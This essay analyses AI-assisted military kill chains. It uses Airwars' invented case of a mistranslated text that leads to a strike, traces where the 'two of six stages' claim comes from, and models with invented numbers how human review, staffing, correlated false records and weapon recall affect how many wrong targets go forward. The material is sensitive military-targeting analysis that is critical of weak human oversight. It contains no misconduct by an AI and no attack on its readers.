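Airwars divides its kill chain into sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment. In the story, an army's enemy has launched attacks from a town across the border, and the army is watching the town. Software flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the army starts tracking every phone that enters.

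1. Someone at the centre sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.
2. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol. Software matches the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man.
3. Another program rates Christo's likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at 7 out of 10, which is exactly the threshold.
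4. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. It includes translated social media posts, contacts in the enemy army, six calls to its members and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst skips the rest and confirms the rating.
5. Commanders send a drone, whose software labels four people as military-aged males loading boxes or crates. The analyst decides that the cargo is probably linked to the recent attacks and recommends a strike.

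"Launching soon" could describe a rocket or a new business. If the translation is misleading, it does more damage than a false fact usually does, because it also makes the decision seem too urgent for the analyst to spend an hour trying to find a translator to check it.

The file on Christo also looks stronger than it is. A man who lives near an army base will probably know soldiers, phone some of them and drive past the gates. Software that treats his contacts, calls and journeys as independent evidence may be counting where he lives three times.

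Airwars says that armed forces already use the technology in the story, but an invented case can't show how often such mistakes happen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes real kill chains similarly in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Khlaaf says armed forces chain together several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, and the flaws feed into one another.

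### Where "two of six" comes from

According to SecurityLab's *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* (2026), a Russian news summary of the report, the report cites a recent book on US military AI for the claim that in some operations people took a direct part in only two of six stages and partly oversaw a third, while the other three ran automatically. In SecurityLab's headline, AI controls four of six stages, but this counts the partly supervised stage as AI-controlled and omits the words "in some operations". The summary does not identify the stages or the book, which is probably Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*.

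A similar count, with a different origin, appears in Eltaher's blog post *Killing More with Less Using AI*, which says that four of six stages are "fully automated or substantially accelerated" and credits Wikipedia. The four stages, identification, location, filtering and prioritisation, match part of Probasco's description of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers identify possible targets, locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. But Probasco doesn't say how many of those steps run without people. In a diagram, Eltaher renames the four stages find, fix, track and target, and leaves "assess" to humans, although Probasco's sequence ends with firing and has no assessment step.

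The number of stages said to be accelerated is poor evidence of how much control people have. "Six stages" can mean Airwars' list, the US doctrinal steps or the sequence in an Army exercise. "Accelerated" is also a much weaker claim than "automated", since an analyst who gets pre-sorted photographs works faster but still does the analysis.

The concern behind it holds whatever the count. *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*, a Cipher Brief review of Manson's book, warns that a person can formally stay in the loop while becoming "a validator of machine-assisted workflows".

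### One thousand nominations

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the people who review targets. Software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. The reviewers check every nomination, and they never reject a correct one.

| Wrong nominations that review catches | Wrong targets that go forward | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
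| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |

The software is identical in all three rows, so a command couldn't learn which row it was in by testing the software alone. The top row is probably optimistic. The West Point cadets switched to wrong advice only about one time in 12, but they had images they could check by eye. The starting figure of 100 could also be too low for software that searches a whole population for a small number of combatants.

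Khlaaf argues that systems with a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent differ little from indiscriminate targeting. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong. If review caught 90 per cent of them, 13 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong. If it caught 10 per cent, the figure would be 57 per cent. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a second claim, that people mostly approve whatever the software recommends.

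### Twelve minutes per target

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the Army's comparison of its 20-person Maven cell with the 2,000-person cell of 2003. If each cell had to process 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day, the Maven cell would have 12 minutes of staff time per target and the 2003 cell would have 20 hours. A thousand targets a day is realistic, since the retired admiral Mark Montgomery says in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the US military was processing roughly that many potential targets daily and striking most of them.

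Twelve minutes per target is an upper limit, because the same 20 people may also have to match weapons to targets and prepare orders. If two of them must look at each target, each person has six minutes per target.

Suppose a thorough check takes 40 minutes and catches 90 per cent of mistakes, while a glance takes 5 minutes and catches 10 per cent. The 20 people have time for 200 thorough checks and 800 glances. If they pick the 200 at random, 74 wrong targets go forward. If they pick the 200 with the oldest evidence, and half the mistakes are among those, 50 go forward.

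Checking all 1,000 thoroughly would take 67 people and leave 10 wrong targets. A command could therefore check everything properly with far fewer than 2,000 staff, so stopping at 20 is a choice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

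### When the second check repeats the first

In the model so far, a careful reviewer could spot any mistake. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from false records, like the entry for the school in Minab, and look sound in the file. The other 40 contain a visible error, such as a mislabelled photograph.

A reviewer who sees only the merged record catches half of the visible mistakes and none of the false records, so 80 wrong targets go forward. A second reviewer with the same file catches half of the 20 visible mistakes that remain, which leaves 70. Further reviewers could never get the number below 60.

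If the second reviewer instead checks an independent source, such as a new satellite image or someone who knows the building, that might expose half of the remaining mistakes. The reviewer would then catch 40 wrong targets, compared with 10 from rereading the file, and the other 40 would go forward.

A command can easily overestimate its safeguards here. Two independent checks that each miss half of all mistakes would let through only 25 of the 100. An officer who knows that two people reviewed every target might assume that figure, but the actual number is 70.

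The Minab target had already passed human review, and more review would have helped only if someone had looked at newer evidence. A June 2026 article in Global Security Review nonetheless cites Minab as evidence that human review is needed.

New evidence loses some of its value if the reviewer already has a conclusion in mind. In Airwars' story, the drone supplied fresh video of the community centre, but the analyst already believed that a launch was imminent and mistook people loading boxes for people loading weapons. A second analyst who watched the video without reading the translated text might have seen a delivery.

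### Which repair helps most

The next table compares three repairs under two sets of assumptions. In the middle column, all 100 mistakes are visible and review catches half. In the right-hand column, the 60 false records are invisible and review catches half of the rest.

| Repair | Wrong targets forward, all mistakes visible | Wrong targets forward, false records invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 |
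| Halve the 60 false records (fusion) | 35 | 50 |
| Halve the 40 other mistakes (sensing and nomination) | 40 | 70 |
| Halve the visible mistakes that review misses | 25 | 70 |

If reviewers can spot every kind of mistake, better review helps most because every target is reviewed. If they can't tell when a record is false, correcting the records prevents three times as many wrong targets as either of the other repairs. A corrected record also stays correct for the next day's targeting.

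Fixing errors early in the chain becomes more important as the number of targets rises. If the software nominates 2,000 targets and the staff stays at 20, reviewers have an average of six minutes per target. That allows about 57 thorough checks, with only a glance at each of the remaining targets. At the old error rate, about 175 wrong targets go forward, compared with 74 at the old volume. If engineers halve the error rate, about 88 wrong targets go forward, which is still more than 74.

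The ability to recall a weapon after launch also reduces the number of wrong attacks. Suppose 50 wrong targets have passed review, and an operator watching the weapon's video would recognise and abort 40 per cent of those attacks. Thirty wrong attacks then take place. If nobody can recall the weapon, all 50 take place, and review before launch would have to catch 70 per cent of mistakes instead of 50 per cent to bring the number back to 30. The weapon's software can also add mistakes. If it steers to the wrong object in 1 per cent of the 900 attacks on correct targets, that makes nine more wrong attacks, with no later check to catch them.

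### Compared with chains of people

Compounding the error rates of each stage overstates the final error rate, because people at later stages correct some earlier mistakes. If each of six stages is right 95 per cent of the time and nobody corrects anything, about 26 per cent of the results are wrong by the end. If people at each stage fix half of the mistakes that reach them, the figure is about 9 per cent.

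Khlaaf, citing an Associated Press investigation, describes a mistake that someone caught. A language model that Israeli forces used to translate intercepted Arabic confused something like "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. The example supports human review, but it gives little indication of how many similar mistakes nobody noticed.

Errors also occur in targeting without AI. Probasco describes the Army's process without Maven as manual and prone to mistakes, from collecting data to granting permission. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), a technical paper, uses the Vincennes disaster as an example. In 1999, people carried the Chinese embassy's old address through every stage without using AI.

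Manual review could also be hasty. Eltaher cites a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson in which a targeting officer estimated that one person could get through 80 potential targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each) and 30 without it (two minutes each). The officer described the work with Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Two minutes is a more realistic baseline for manual review than the model's 20 hours, and it leaves little time for checking.

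Whether AI leads to fewer wrong targets depends on how many targets the commander would have attacked without it. Suppose staff working by hand nominate 100 targets, 15 of them wrong, while software nominates 1,000, 100 of them wrong, and review catches half of the mistakes in both cases. Seven or eight wrong targets then get through review with manual nomination, and 50 with AI. If the commander would have attacked on the larger scale anyway, AI is the better choice, because 75 wrong targets would have got through at the manual error rate. But if the commander attacks on that scale only because of the software, it has added more than 40 wrong targets.

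*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, but the Somalia figures are not enough to show whether Maven or manual targeting is more accurate. A command could test this by giving a manual cell and a Maven cell the same practice targets, some with false records planted in them, and counting how many of the targets with false records each cell approves.
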